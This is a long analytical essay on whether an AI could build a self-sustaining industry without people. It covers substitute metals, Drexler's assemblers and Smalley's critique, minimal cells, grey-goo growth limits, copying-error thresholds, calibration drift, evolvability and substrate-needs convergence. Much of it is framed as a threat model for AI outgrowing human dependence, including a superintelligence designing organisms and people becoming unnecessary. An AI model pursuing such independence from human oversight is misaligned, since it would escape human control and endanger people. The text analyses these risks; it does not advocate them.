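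Their study compared substitutes with the performance people now expect from products. A machine economy might function with lower performance, just as Byrnes suggests that an AI could use lithography too slow for any company. In the later *Criticality of metals and metalloids* (2015), Graedel and colleagues found that supply risk was the main concern for many metals used in new electronics, such as gallium. A system that controlled its own refineries could reduce that risk, but it would still depend on the industries that produce such metals as by-products.

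Motors can work without rare earths. In an induction motor, currents in the rotor create the magnetic field, so it needs no permanent magnets, but those currents waste energy as heat. Ferrite magnets, made mostly of iron oxide, have a field about a third as strong as that of neodymium magnets, so a simple motor that uses them needs roughly three times the volume for the same turning force. The extra size and weight matter little for a pump bolted to the floor, but in a robot's arm, a heavier elbow motor needs a stronger shoulder motor to lift it, and the whole robot then needs a bigger battery.

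Hydraulic joints avoid the problem by moving the main motor out of the joint. One pump supplies pressurized oil to the whole robot, and a valve at each joint, which a very small motor can operate, controls the flow. Boston Dynamics built earlier versions of its humanoid robot Atlas this way, and they were strong enough to do backflips. But hydraulic systems leak, lose energy in their valves and depend on precisely machined parts and seals that wear out. The company replaced the hydraulic Atlas with an electric one in 2024.

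Aluminium can replace copper in power cables. It conducts about 60 per cent as well, so the cable has to be thicker, but it weighs about half as much. Chipmakers also used aluminium for the wiring inside chips until the late 1990s, when they began switching to copper because it conducts better and resists electromigration. An AI that went back to aluminium would need one fewer pure metal in its fab, but its chips would be slower and might wear out sooner.

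## Nanomachines and engineered cells

A single-celled alga builds itself from water, carbon dioxide, sunlight and a few dissolved minerals. It needs no mine, fab or warehouse of spare parts. Nanomachines that worked similarly would avoid many of the difficulties that robots and fabs face.

Machines that copied themselves within hours, as Cotra imagines, would also have much less trouble with wear. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. But a machine that copied itself in an hour and lasted a week could make 168 copies, so the population would grow even if 98 per cent of them never worked.

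Engineers could try to build rigid machines that put molecules in place mechanically, or they could redesign living cells, which already copy themselves.

### From assemblers to factories

Eric Drexler proposed the mechanical approach. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), he argued that people who learned to design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he called such a device an assembler and predicted that it would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*). He imagined an assembler that copied itself every thousand seconds. If each copy did the same and the chemicals lasted, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours.

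In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a desktop factory whose smallest devices would join molecular parts. Conveyors would carry the results to larger devices that build larger things. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called systems without such machines simpler and more efficient. A device fixed inside a factory doesn't have to find its own raw materials, move around or contain everything needed to copy itself.

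Drexler still expected that these factories could make more factories, so an AI could use them to grow. His later design is safer than a free-living replicator and probably easier to build, but less self-sufficient, because something else would have to supply purified chemicals, electricity and cooling.

### What an assembler would need

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that the simplest assembler that could work alone would contain at least 70 million atoms, about as much matter as the smallest cell that could live independently. That total includes two arms of about 4 million atoms each and a simple computer. If each arm placed a million molecules a second, he thought the assembler might copy itself in about 100 seconds.

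A self-copying nanomachine would need the right elements in the right proportions. Published designs for diamond-like nanomachines use eight main elements, and Freitas compared the amounts they need with the amounts in living matter and rock. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to need, making up about 4 to 8 per cent of the designs but only 0.2 per cent of living matter. Collecting enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long. As in NASA's lunar factory, one scarce element could delay the whole process, though a different design might need less of it.

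The arms would also have to hold molecules steady while heat shook them. If an arm resists sideways movement with stiffness s, thermal motion moves its tip by a typical distance

σ = √(kT / s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm with a hundredth of that stiffness wanders by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the whole distance. Drexler therefore wanted to build with stiff materials such as diamond.

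Small increases in stiffness greatly reduce errors. Suppose a placement fails whenever the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres to either side of its target. The stiffer arm would fail about once in a million placements. If it placed one atom at a time, it would make about 60 mistakes building a 70-million-atom copy. Doubling its stiffness would cut the failure rate to less than one in 100 billion, and most copies would have no such mistakes.

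Even molecules in exactly the right place can react in the wrong way. The tool at the end of the arm must hold its load firmly, release it at the right moment and pick up another without changing its own shape. The machine must also detect when a step has failed. In an example from Freitas, a sensor 10 nanometres across measures a force of 10 piconewtons. Thermal noise makes 0.2 per cent of its readings wrong at room temperature, 3 per cent at about 230 °C and 16 per cent at about 730 °C.

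Fast copying would produce a lot of heat. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product would release about 100 megajoules. At that rate, a kilogram of assemblers copying themselves every 100 seconds would give off a megawatt, about as much as 1,400 accelerators running at 700 watts each. Drexler thinks nearly reversible reactions could in theory cut the energy released a thousandfold, but Freitas knew of no design that did this. For comparison, Freitas and Merkle estimate that the bacterium *E. coli* uses about 48 megajoules per kilogram to copy itself.

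Every assembler needs instructions as well as power. Merkle suggested broadcasting the same instructions to many assemblers, so that each could have a simpler computer. The assemblers would then all depend on the transmitter, so losing it would be a common-cause failure.

No assembler exists to build the first one. In 2003, Drexler proposed starting with molecules that assemble themselves into simple machines in water. These machines would give engineers limited control over where reactions happen, which they could use to build better machines. Metzger and colleagues proposed developing lunar industry in a similar way, but their plan could start with robots and 3D printers.

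### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about whether an assembler is physically possible.

Smalley argued in 2001 that controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once, so an assembler would need several fingers. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they moved would stick to them. Drexler answered that his assemblers would have no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes also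 work without fingers.

Smalley then asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He wrote that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make crystals of silicon, steel or copper. He also asked what chemistry the machine would use if it worked without water.

Drexler said that his factories would use conveyors and arms instead of enzymes to bring molecules together in a fixed position. This, he argued, would prevent most unwanted reactions and give the right one many chances to happen. He said that computers, redundancy and ordinary engineering would deal with errors and broken parts. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually cause a reaction, but not the one the designer wanted, because the result depends on the movements of many atoms. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very,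 very short".

Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley also overstated the need for water, as chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents that are almost free of it. But only experiments could settle his last objection, which was about how many reactions would work. In the same year, physicists in Japan used a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom off a surface by mechanical force and put one back. Some reactions of this kind have therefore been shown to work, but still only a few.

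The physicist Richard Jones thought that Drexler's machines broke no law of physics but were the least promising route to advanced nanotechnology. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he explains that at the nanoscale, water would act like an extremely thick liquid, molecules would constantly knock a machine about and bend its parts, and the machine would probably stick to the first surface it touched. Cells make use of these conditions, since random motion carries their molecules around and sticky surfaces help proteins to assemble and change shape. Jones therefore favoured soft machines modelled on biology.

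A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The hard limits of hard nanotech* replied that microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This shows that thermal motion alone does not rule out Drexler's approach. But these microscopes are large, stiff instruments that people maintain, so they are weaker evidence about an arm made of 4 million atoms. Drexler's factories would also keep water out, so Jones's objection is strongest against replicators that live in the open, the kind that would need the least outside help.

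The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) describes self-assembly as a feasible way to make materials and simple devices, but not to make very complex objects, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts, until almost every object is defective. A bacterial ribosome can assemble itself in a test tube from about 55 proteins and several pieces of RNA, but other ribosomes had to make those proteins.

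The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to shaping materials atom by atom. It calculated that industrial chipmaking would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if its smallest features kept halving in size every five years. To make large objects, Drexler's systems would also need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. According to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found the reliability of future manufacturing systems very hard to predict and wanted experiments to support such predictions. Few such experiments followed. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* reports that there has been no substantial effort since 2008 to settle the dispute between Jones and Drexler.

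### Building atom by atom

The most useful technique so far starts with a silicon surface covered in a single layer of hydrogen atoms. An electric current from a very sharp microscope tip removes chosen hydrogen atoms, and other atoms can then bond to the bare spots. In 2004 scientists in Australia used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. In December 2025 the company Silicon Quantum Computing, which grew out of that research, described a quantum processor built around nine phosphorus atoms in two clusters.

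Placing atoms has also become more reliable. In 2024 a team led by University College London reported placing single arsenic atoms in the intended sites in silicon about 97 per cent of the time. That is a very good result for this kind of work, but at that rate a structure of 100 atoms would come out perfect only about one time in 20 unless someone found and corrected the mistakes.

In 2025 researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported an experiment closer to Drexler's idea. They fixed molecules designed for the task to a silicon surface and brought a microscope tip up to them. The molecules repeatedly pulled single hydrogen atoms off the tip. The researchers hope to use the same arrangement with other elements, and to add atoms as well as remove them.

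Moving or removing one atom with these methods usually takes seconds or minutes, while Freitas assumed a million operations a second. A single tip would take more than two years to place 70 million atoms at one atom a second, and 133 years at one atom a minute. Many tips working together would be faster, but each would need its own positioning and checking.

The structures are also mostly flat patterns on silicon or metal. An assembler would need moving parts, a computer and reusable tools, and nobody appears to have built any of these atom by atom in a form that could help make another assembler. The microscope used to build the structures usually sits in a vacuum chamber and needs pumps, electronics and people to prepare the sample, so for now atom-by-atom construction depends on the same industries as other precision instruments.

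### Replicators made of DNA

DNA has made copying easier to demonstrate because matching strands bind to each other. In 2017 researchers at New York University made flat "rafts" of folded DNA. Loose rafts attached to matching rafts in a joined pattern, ultraviolet light bonded the loose rafts together, and heat separated this copy from the original. The number of copies doubled in each cycle and passed 7 million after 24 cycles. In 2023 a team that included some of the same researchers described a DNA device about 100 nanometres across that could grip, align and join parts in three dimensions, including the parts of another device like itself.

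The rafts could not make DNA, so the experimenters supplied the finished DNA parts in both cases. Laboratory equipment supplied the light and temperature changes. On the scale that NASA's team proposed, the rafts are in Phase A, like the Cornell cubes. They are better evidence of fast copying than the cubes because millions of parts self-assembled in a liquid, but they are no closer to material closure.

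Designs on paper also look simpler than they are when the designer assumes ready-made parts. *Self-Folding Self-Replication* (Lano, 2024) describes machines that begin as a chain of blocks and fold into shape, as proteins do. Folding cut one machine from 140 blocks to 27, and the smallest self-copying design has about 40. But Lano assumes an unlimited supply of ready-made blocks, including some that can move, glue or recognise other blocks, much as von Neumann assumed a sea of parts for his robot.

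### What the smallest cells need

Cells meet all the requirements that Drexler set for himself, though in a very different way. They collect their own materials, check their DNA for errors, get rid of heat and replace their parts. Therefore, no law of physics rules out microscopic machines that sustain themselves. Biologists have removed genes from bacteria until little more than the essential ones remained, to learn how few parts such a machine needs.

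The best-known result is JCVI-syn3.0, which researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2016. They started with a bacterium that had 901 genes and cut it down to 473, fewer than any natural organism that can grow by itself in the laboratory. About 41 per cent of the remaining genes help the cell read its DNA and make proteins. Another 18 per cent build and run its membrane, 17 per cent handle the chemistry inside the cell, and 7 per cent copy and maintain the DNA. The researchers could not assign the rest to any of these groups. In all, they did not know exactly what 149 of the genes did, although later work has explained some of them.

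JCVI-syn3.0 doubles in about three hours, but only in a very rich growth medium. People supply sugar, amino acids, vitamins, fats and the building blocks of DNA, partly in the form of blood serum from cattle. A bacterium can lose the genes for making an amino acid and still grow if the medium already contains that amino acid. So JCVI-syn3.0 shows how few genes a cell needs when people supply most of the molecules it would otherwise have to make.

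A cell that has to make more of what it needs requires more genes. *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny ocean bacterium that lives on sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, has at least about 1,700. By contrast, in 2025 researchers in Japan and Canada described a microbe, apparently a parasite, with fewer than 200 genes for proteins. It seems to use most of these to copy itself, and it probably gets nearly everything else from its host. Factories face the same trade-off. A replicator can be very simple if it imports most of what it needs, but then it can operate only where those imports are available.

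JCVI-syn3.0 also needed an existing cell to start from. Researchers made its DNA from chemicals and put it into another bacterium, which supplied the ribosomes and membrane for the first new cells. Other researchers are trying to make a cell entirely from separate molecules. Some have put DNA, ribosomes and a few dozen purified proteins inside tiny fatty bubbles. The DNA encodes the proteins that copy it, so the bubbles can copy their DNA, but they cannot make new ribosomes or replace all their other proteins. Nobody appears to have built a bubble that can keep growing and dividing when supplied only with simple chemicals.

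Xenobots are much larger, though still less than a millimetre across. They are clumps of frog cells that swim in a dish. In 2021 a team from Tufts University, the University of Vermont and Harvard reported that clumps of about 3,000 cells could push loose frog cells into piles, some of which became new swimmers. The process usually stopped after a generation or two, but software found a C-shaped design that lasted for up to four. People had to add fresh cells to the dish for each new generation. The xenobots assembled finished parts, which were living cells far more complicated than anything the team could have built.

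### Limits on runaway growth

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that replicators able to survive in the open might spread until they had consumed the living world, a scenario he called "grey goo". Freitas later examined how fast this could happen. He thought such replicators could appear only after long, deliberate effort and were very unlikely to arise by accident.

His replicators would use living matter because it contains both carbon and energy. Rock has hardly any carbon and almost no usable energy. Without other limits, the mass of a population that copies itself continuously is

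M = M₀ × e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ the replication time. Going from one 70-million-atom machine to all the carbon in living things takes about 76 times τ. If τ is 100 seconds, that is a little over two hours.

Such calculations are poor predictions of what would really happen. If a bacterium and its descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. But real bacteria run out of food, and viruses and other microbes kill them. Jones also argues that evolution has had billions of years to fit life to its surroundings, and he would be surprised if engineers could do better.

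Freitas found that heat would limit nanomachines to converting living matter much more slowly than they could copy themselves. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting the roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter on Earth would release 5 × 10²³ joules. Earth must warm to radiate extra heat, because the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. By his formula, a planet 4 °C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ extra watts, roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use. At that rate, the conversion would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

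Faster replicators would heat the planet more. Replicators that finished in 12 days would heat its surface to the boiling point of water. Freitas hoped that the warming would reveal the replicators while people still had time to stop them.

This limit depends heavily on energy efficiency. If each kilogram released only 0.1 megajoules, the conversion could take about 14 hours with the same 4 °C of warming. Peter McCluskey also objected that replicators could carry heat away from where they were feeding and would not need to convert most living matter quickly. They might do enormous damage long before they finished.

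Freitas's calculation is more convincing as a limit on total growth than as a defence. That limit would also apply to a nanomachine economy after people had gone. However fast each machine could copy itself, the population could not release heat faster than its surroundings removed it.

### Can intelligence replace experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They think such an AI could design living machines very quickly. They describe trees as self-replicating factories that turn air into wood. They believe that the tools for building custom organisms mostly exist already, but that people lack an understanding of DNA's "design language". Their best guess is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn it.

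Timothy Lee, who debated self-sufficiency with Cotra, disputes this in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He points out that Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI models as too complex for their makers to predict, because developers grow them through training instead of designing how they work. Lee thinks living organisms are also too complex to predict, so any designer, however intelligent, would have to test its designs in the real world, which is slow and often goes wrong.

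The history of the minimal cell supports him. The Venter Institute's researchers first tried to design its genome mainly from what biologists already knew, but that design did not produce a living cell. They succeeded only after disrupting genes one by one to see which mattered. But Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they would expect this from designers who did not understand a third of the genes in the genome that finally worked.

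AI has already replaced some experiments in biology. Programs can now predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes, while measuring a single one used to take months or years. They learned from more than 100,000 structures that people had measured in laboratories. This suggests that an AI can skip many experiments in areas where people have already done a lot of them, but there is no comparable record of which custom organisms lived and which died.

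The time needed to design an organism depends less on the number of experiments than on how many must wait for earlier results. In 2025 researchers in California used AI to design complete genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 worked. A success rate of 5 per cent was enough because they could test the designs in parallel. But that virus has only 11 genes and uses its host's ribosomes and energy supply. A free-living cell has far more parts that could fail to work together, so designing a new one would probably take several rounds of testing.

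A project that needed ten three-week rounds would take about seven months. That is much longer than Yudkowsky and Soares's week, but much shorter than the three years that ten rounds of chipmaking experiments would take. Lee's argument is good reason to doubt that a week would be enough, but it doesn't show that the work would take decades, especially for an AI that could run many laboratories at once.

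An AI could use engineered organisms that live in the wild to produce fuel and materials, but it would still need chips until someone finds a way to run it on cells or molecular machines. Brains show that cells can form powerful computers, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. But brains take years to grow, and nobody knows how to put an AI model into one.

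## Copying errors, robustness and the ability to adapt

A system that copies itself for long enough will make mistakes. Some change the stored design, while others leave it intact but produce machines that do not match it. Even a system that copied itself perfectly could fail if its surroundings changed and its design did not. For machines, protecting the stored design is the easiest of these problems, though people who discuss copying errors often treat it as the whole problem.

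### How long a design can be

In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a description can be before copying errors destroy it. Suppose a description has L symbols and each has a probability q of copying correctly. The chance that a whole copy is perfect is qᴸ. Suppose also that a machine with the perfect description makes σ copies for every one that a machine with a flawed description makes. If flawed descriptions almost never change back, the perfect one survives only if

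σ × qᴸ > 1.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln q is close to 1 − q when errors are rare, gives

L < ln σ / (1 − q).

This limit is the error threshold. A perfect description longer than this dies out, even though machines that have it do best, because errors spoil its copies faster than its advantage can replace them. If σ is 2 and one symbol in 100 is copied wrongly, the limit is 69 symbols. With one error per million symbols, it is about 690,000. Accuracy matters much more than advantage, since raising σ from 2 to 10 only about triples the limit.

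Living cells can be well within the limit. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) measured about three errors per 100 million DNA letters per generation in a slightly larger version of JCVI-syn3.0, the minimal bacterium. This rate was similar to that of its larger ancestor and among the highest recorded for any cell. The minimal cell's genome has just over half a million letters, so about 98 per cent of copies have no new errors. If σ were 2, the genome could be roughly 40 times as long and still be within the limit.

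A factory's design would probably be much longer. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, which considers self-copying machines on the Moon, Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve one error per billion bits. At that rate, again with σ at 2, the longest design that could survive is about 87 megabytes. They would prefer one error per million billion bits, which would allow 87 terabytes.

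### Checksums and spare copies

Eigen's formula assumes that nothing checks the copies, but a computer can check them. One method uses a checksum, a short number that the computer calculates from a block of data. If a block and its copy have different checksums, the computer copies the block again.

Suppose a factory copies a one-terabyte design in blocks of a million bits, with one error per billion bits. About 8,000 of the 8 million blocks will contain an error. A 32-bit checksum fails to detect a random error only about once in 4.3 billion times, so the chance that any bad block goes undetected is about two in a million.

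The factory also needs an accurate original to copy from. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 10 billion chance of flipping in any month. A single copy of a design with about 8 trillion bits would then gain about 800 errors a month. If the factory keeps three copies and corrects each bit by monthly majority vote, an error survives only if the same bit flips in two copies in the same month. That would happen somewhere in the design about once every 350,000 years.

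Error-correcting codes need less extra storage. A common spacecraft code adds 32 bytes to every 223 and can repair up to 16 wrong bytes in each block. The computers that do the checking can also make mistakes, but Gács proved in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* that a row of simple computers can work reliably even if each one errs at a constant rate. Von Neumann's earlier proof assumed error-free wiring between components.

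A fire could destroy a whole storage site, so the copies should be far apart. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, showed that a design has some chance of lasting for ever if the number of independent copies grows with the logarithm of time. Suppose each site has a one in ten chance of burning down in any year, and the system replaces lost copies at the end of the year. It keeps four copies for the first nine years, six until year 99, eight until year 999, and so on. Its chance of ever losing every copy is about one in a thousand.

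These methods don't protect against a mistake that reaches every copy. If an AI approves a faulty update and sends it to every site, the checksums will all match.

### When machines stop matching the design

A perfect design can still produce faulty machines. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's example of what he called "physical mutation", in which a robot arm with a construction error may build arms that tend to have the same error. A checksum would not detect this because the blueprint has not changed.

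Whether such errors die out depends on how much of its parent's error each machine inherits. Suppose every new machine has a fresh error a, plus a fraction b of its parent's error. If Eₙ is the error in generation n, then

Eₙ₊₁ = a + bEₙ.

If each machine inherits a fraction b of its parent's error and adds a fresh error a, the error settles at a / (1 − b) when b is below 1. With a fresh error of 1 micrometre per generation, it settles at 2 micrometres if machines inherit half the error, and at 10 if they inherit nine-tenths. If they inherit all of it, the error grows by 1 micrometre every generation. Fresh errors in random directions would partly cancel, but even then the typical total would reach 10 micrometres after 100 generations of full inheritance.

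Ribosomes have a similar problem because they make the proteins for new ribosomes. In mathematical models from the 1970s, ribosomes' errors either settle at a steady level, as they normally do in cells, or grow until the cell can no longer make working proteins.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that copying errors would build up in self-copying space probes until they could no longer reproduce, which could explain why no alien probes seem to have reached the solar system. In his illustration, each generation works 5 per cent less well than the one before and takes longer to copy itself. Copying stops after 45 generations, when the probes fall below 10 per cent of their original function. If each generation travels 5 light years, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home.

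Kowald's probes fail because nothing corrects the inherited damage. He accepts that better checks could prevent the failure, but thinks no civilisation would want them, because checks take time and equipment and he expects mortal designers to prefer faster results. This argument about motives has little force against an AI that planned to keep its industry running indefinitely. The trade-off between accuracy and speed would remain, so a factory with weaker checks might outgrow a more accurate one for many generations before it failed.

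Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, argues that error-correcting codes can prevent mutations to any degree the designer chooses. That is a good reply to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought self-copying probes would evolve beyond control, but it doesn't answer Kowald, because the errors in Kowald's model occur without any bits changing. Ellery also says that spreading through the Galaxy would take only 23 generations. In Kowald's model, after 23 generations the probes would retain 31 per cent of their function but would have travelled only 115 light years.

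### Measuring without outside help

To stop errors from accumulating, a factory has to compare each part with the design instead of with the machine that made it. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on a personal website, distinguishes errors in data, which codes can correct, from physical errors such as a drifting dimension, which require measurement, feedback and testing. The instruments that take these measurements also drift.

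If a factory uses each steel gauge to make the next, and the gauge in use wears down by a micrometre a year, the factory's parts may be 30 micrometres too small after 30 years, even though every one passed inspection. The parts may still fit one another but no longer fit older machines or parts from another factory. Testing finished machines would catch some of these faults but might not show which instrument caused them.

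If two gauges disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. A third gauge can resolve this only if it was calibrated independently. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about a century, the cylinder and its official copies came to differ by around 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell which had changed. Scientists now define the kilogram by a constant of nature.

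A machine economy could also use natural references for measurement, taking length from the wavelength of a laser tuned to a particular molecule, time from caesium atoms, and temperature from the point at which ice, water and vapour exist together. These references don't wear out, but the instruments that use them do, so the factory would need several, preferably of different designs, and the ability to replace them. It would therefore also have to make precision lasers and vacuum equipment.

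Some methods of reaching high accuracy need very little equipment. In the nineteenth century, the British engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted a way to make flat metal plates by comparing three of them in pairs and scraping off the high spots. The method needs three plates because two can fit perfectly if one bulges and the other is hollow, while three can all fit one another, in every position, only if they are all flat. The finished plates can be flatter than anything the workshop had before, so machines do not have to be less accurate than the tools that made them.

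### Robustness and evolvability

Accurate copying and measurement would not help a factory adapt when conditions changed. Designers disagree about whether self-copying machines should be able to adapt by evolving. According to *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, von Neumann wanted machines that could survive some mutations and pass them on, because he was trying to explain how complicated machines could evolve from simple ones. Freitas and Merkle want to prevent evolution for safety, and suggest a checksum that stops any machine with an altered design from copying itself. Ellery and Eiben would also stop the machines from learning and make them depend on supplies that people could cut off. Even so, they think some divergence is inevitable in a growing population and that their codes may only slow evolution.

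Freitas and Merkle expect random changes to a designed machine to break it far more often than they improve it. Organisms tolerate random changes better because they evolved through many small changes, each of which left a working organism.

Andreas Wagner, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Zurich, argues that robustness can help a population evolve in the long run, even though selection cannot act on a mutation that has no effect. If many mutations are harmless, a population can come to contain many different working genomes. Each genome has a different set of new traits one mutation away, so the population as a whole can reach more new traits than if all its members were identical.

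The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart note that if a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it as the body develops, without separate mutations. A robot could have a similar advantage if its software measured a new arm and adjusted to it. If a longer arm instead required five independent changes, each with a one in a thousand chance, all five would occur together only once in a million billion attempts.

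Protecting against one danger can also reduce protection against another. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle describe systems that cope very well with the shocks their designers expected and badly with others. Suppose that using r units of a resource to protect against one type of shock reduces the damage from each such shock to 1/r. To minimise average damage, a designer with a fixed amount of the resource should divide it among the types in proportion to the square root of each type's frequency.

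If 99 shocks in 100 are storms and the other is an earthquake, the designer spends about ten times as much on storms. Average damage is then 40 per cent lower than with an even split. But if the frequencies were reversed and the spending stayed the same, average damage would be more than five times as high as with an even split. An AI that had learned to run industry from human records might also prepare for the wrong mix of shocks, because those records come from a world in which people put out fires, maintained dams and cleared roads.

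### An evolved circuit and an evolving cell

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, showed that evolution can produce very fragile hardware. His program made random changes to the wiring of a chip that software can reconfigure, and kept the better versions. After a few thousand generations, a circuit in an area of 100 logic cells could tell a low tone from a high one without the clock signal that digital circuits normally use.

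Some of these cells had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them in a fixed state. It apparently depended on physical side effects that engineers usually try to avoid. It worked properly only over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the range during the experiment. It also worked less well when moved to another part of the same chip, but about 100 more generations of evolution restored its performance. Thompson later obtained more robust circuits by testing candidates on several chips at different temperatures.

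The minimal cell was better at recovering from damage. Removing almost half of its genes had cut its fitness by 53 per cent, measured in competition with the larger cell. Moger-Reischer and colleagues then let it grow for 300 days, or 2,000 generations, after which it competed as well as the larger cell had at the start. It recovered through mutations in its remaining genes, without regaining the lost ones. Each population had more than 10 million cells, enough for mutations to hit every letter of the genome over 250 times.

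The researchers supplied the same rich food throughout, so the cell did not have to evolve the ability to make anything it had been importing. The experiment is strong evidence that a simple replicator can regain lost speed, but it provides little evidence about whether one could become more self-sufficient.

Factories could not recover this way. If each factory took a year to replicate, 2,000 generations would take 2,000 years, and a machine economy could hardly spare 10 million factories for random experiments. Nanomachines that copied themselves within hours could do it. Simulated designs could too, but the simulations would have to include whatever mattered in the real world, and Thompson's circuit shows how hard that could be.

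### Can design replace evolution?

Blair Fix, a political economist, argued in 2023 that there is no evidence that anything except very long evolution can produce a self-sustaining body. In his view, survival depends less on intelligence than on competence, which organisms acquired through an enormous amount of trial and error, without understanding what they were doing. He thinks the best way to create self-sustaining artificial life would be to build a cell and let it evolve for a billion years, though it would probably still die out.

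Every self-sustaining body we know of evolved, but engineers can test a part separately, plan several changes ahead and run simulations, which evolution can't do. They also don't need to understand a system completely first. For example, when the first design for the minimal cell failed, researchers ran experiments to fix it. According to *Trimming the genomic fat*, these identified genes that the cell could survive without but needed to grow well, and the researchers kept them. Directed experiments did in a few years what Fix would leave to blind variation, although the researchers were simplifying an evolved cell, which is much easier than inventing one.

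Fix also gave driving as an example of a skill that engineers struggle to reproduce in machines. Companies now run driverless taxis in several cities, though people still clean and repair the cars.

Human industry is the nearest thing to a designed system that maintains itself, and it developed over centuries rather than billions of years. But it includes people, who evolved and who handle problems its designers did not foresee. Fix's argument is strongest if only people can handle such problems.

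AI can already do some of the work of designing hardware. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests select the best. It found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for Google's accelerators, which Google planned to use in a future chip after engineers had checked it. This process is a kind of evolution, but much faster than blind variation because the models propose changes that are likely to work.

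In December 2025 the start-up Quilter said that its AI had laid out the circuit boards of a small computer with 843 components, and that the computer worked the first time it was switched on. People spent about 38 hours on the project. In March 2026 another start-up, Verkor, reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The layout was designed for a hypothetical manufacturing process intended for research, so no fab could make the chip as drawn.

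In each case, people set the goal and provided the design tools. They would also have to manufacture any hardware and measure how it behaved. Those measurements matter most for adaptation, because a simulator based on today's fabs may be wrong about a dirtier fab or a new material, and an AI would have to run its own experiments to correct it.

### Selection among machines

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that self-sufficient AI would also change in ways nobody chose. They call this "substrate-needs convergence". The substrate is the physical material the AI runs on.

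Landry and Ellen start from the fact that a self-sufficient system has to keep replacing and modifying its hardware and software. Some variants will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last longer or spread. These variants will become more common, whether or not any AI intends it, and over time the system will make its surroundings more suitable for machines. Machines and people need different conditions. Dry nitrogen, for example, may have helped Microsoft's underwater servers last, but people cannot breathe it. Landry and Ellen conclude that the changes would eventually be lethal to people, and that no control system could predict and correct them all.

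The usual reply is that an AI could protect its goals with error-correcting codes strong enough to keep them from ever changing by accident. The calculations above suggest that this is realistic for stored data. Ellen answers that codes protect data but don't control the effects machines have on the world. He is right that they would not stop physical mutations like Phoenix's faulty arm, or harmful side effects of changes the AI made deliberately.

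But selection of this kind could be very slow. Suppose one factory in a million has a variation that lets it make 1 per cent more copies per generation. The variant would take about 1,400 generations to become as common as the original. That is 1,400 years if each generation takes a year, but less than four years for software that copies itself daily. The variants would slowly decline if an AI supervising the factories removed 1 per cent of them in every generation.

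The supervisor would therefore have to recognise the type of variant, but would not have to catch every one. This would be fairly easy if the change were in a design file, because comparing the file with the original would reveal it. It would be much harder if every file were correct and the factories merely released slightly more heat or waste than their designers intended.

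## How many people AI would still need, and what that means for risk

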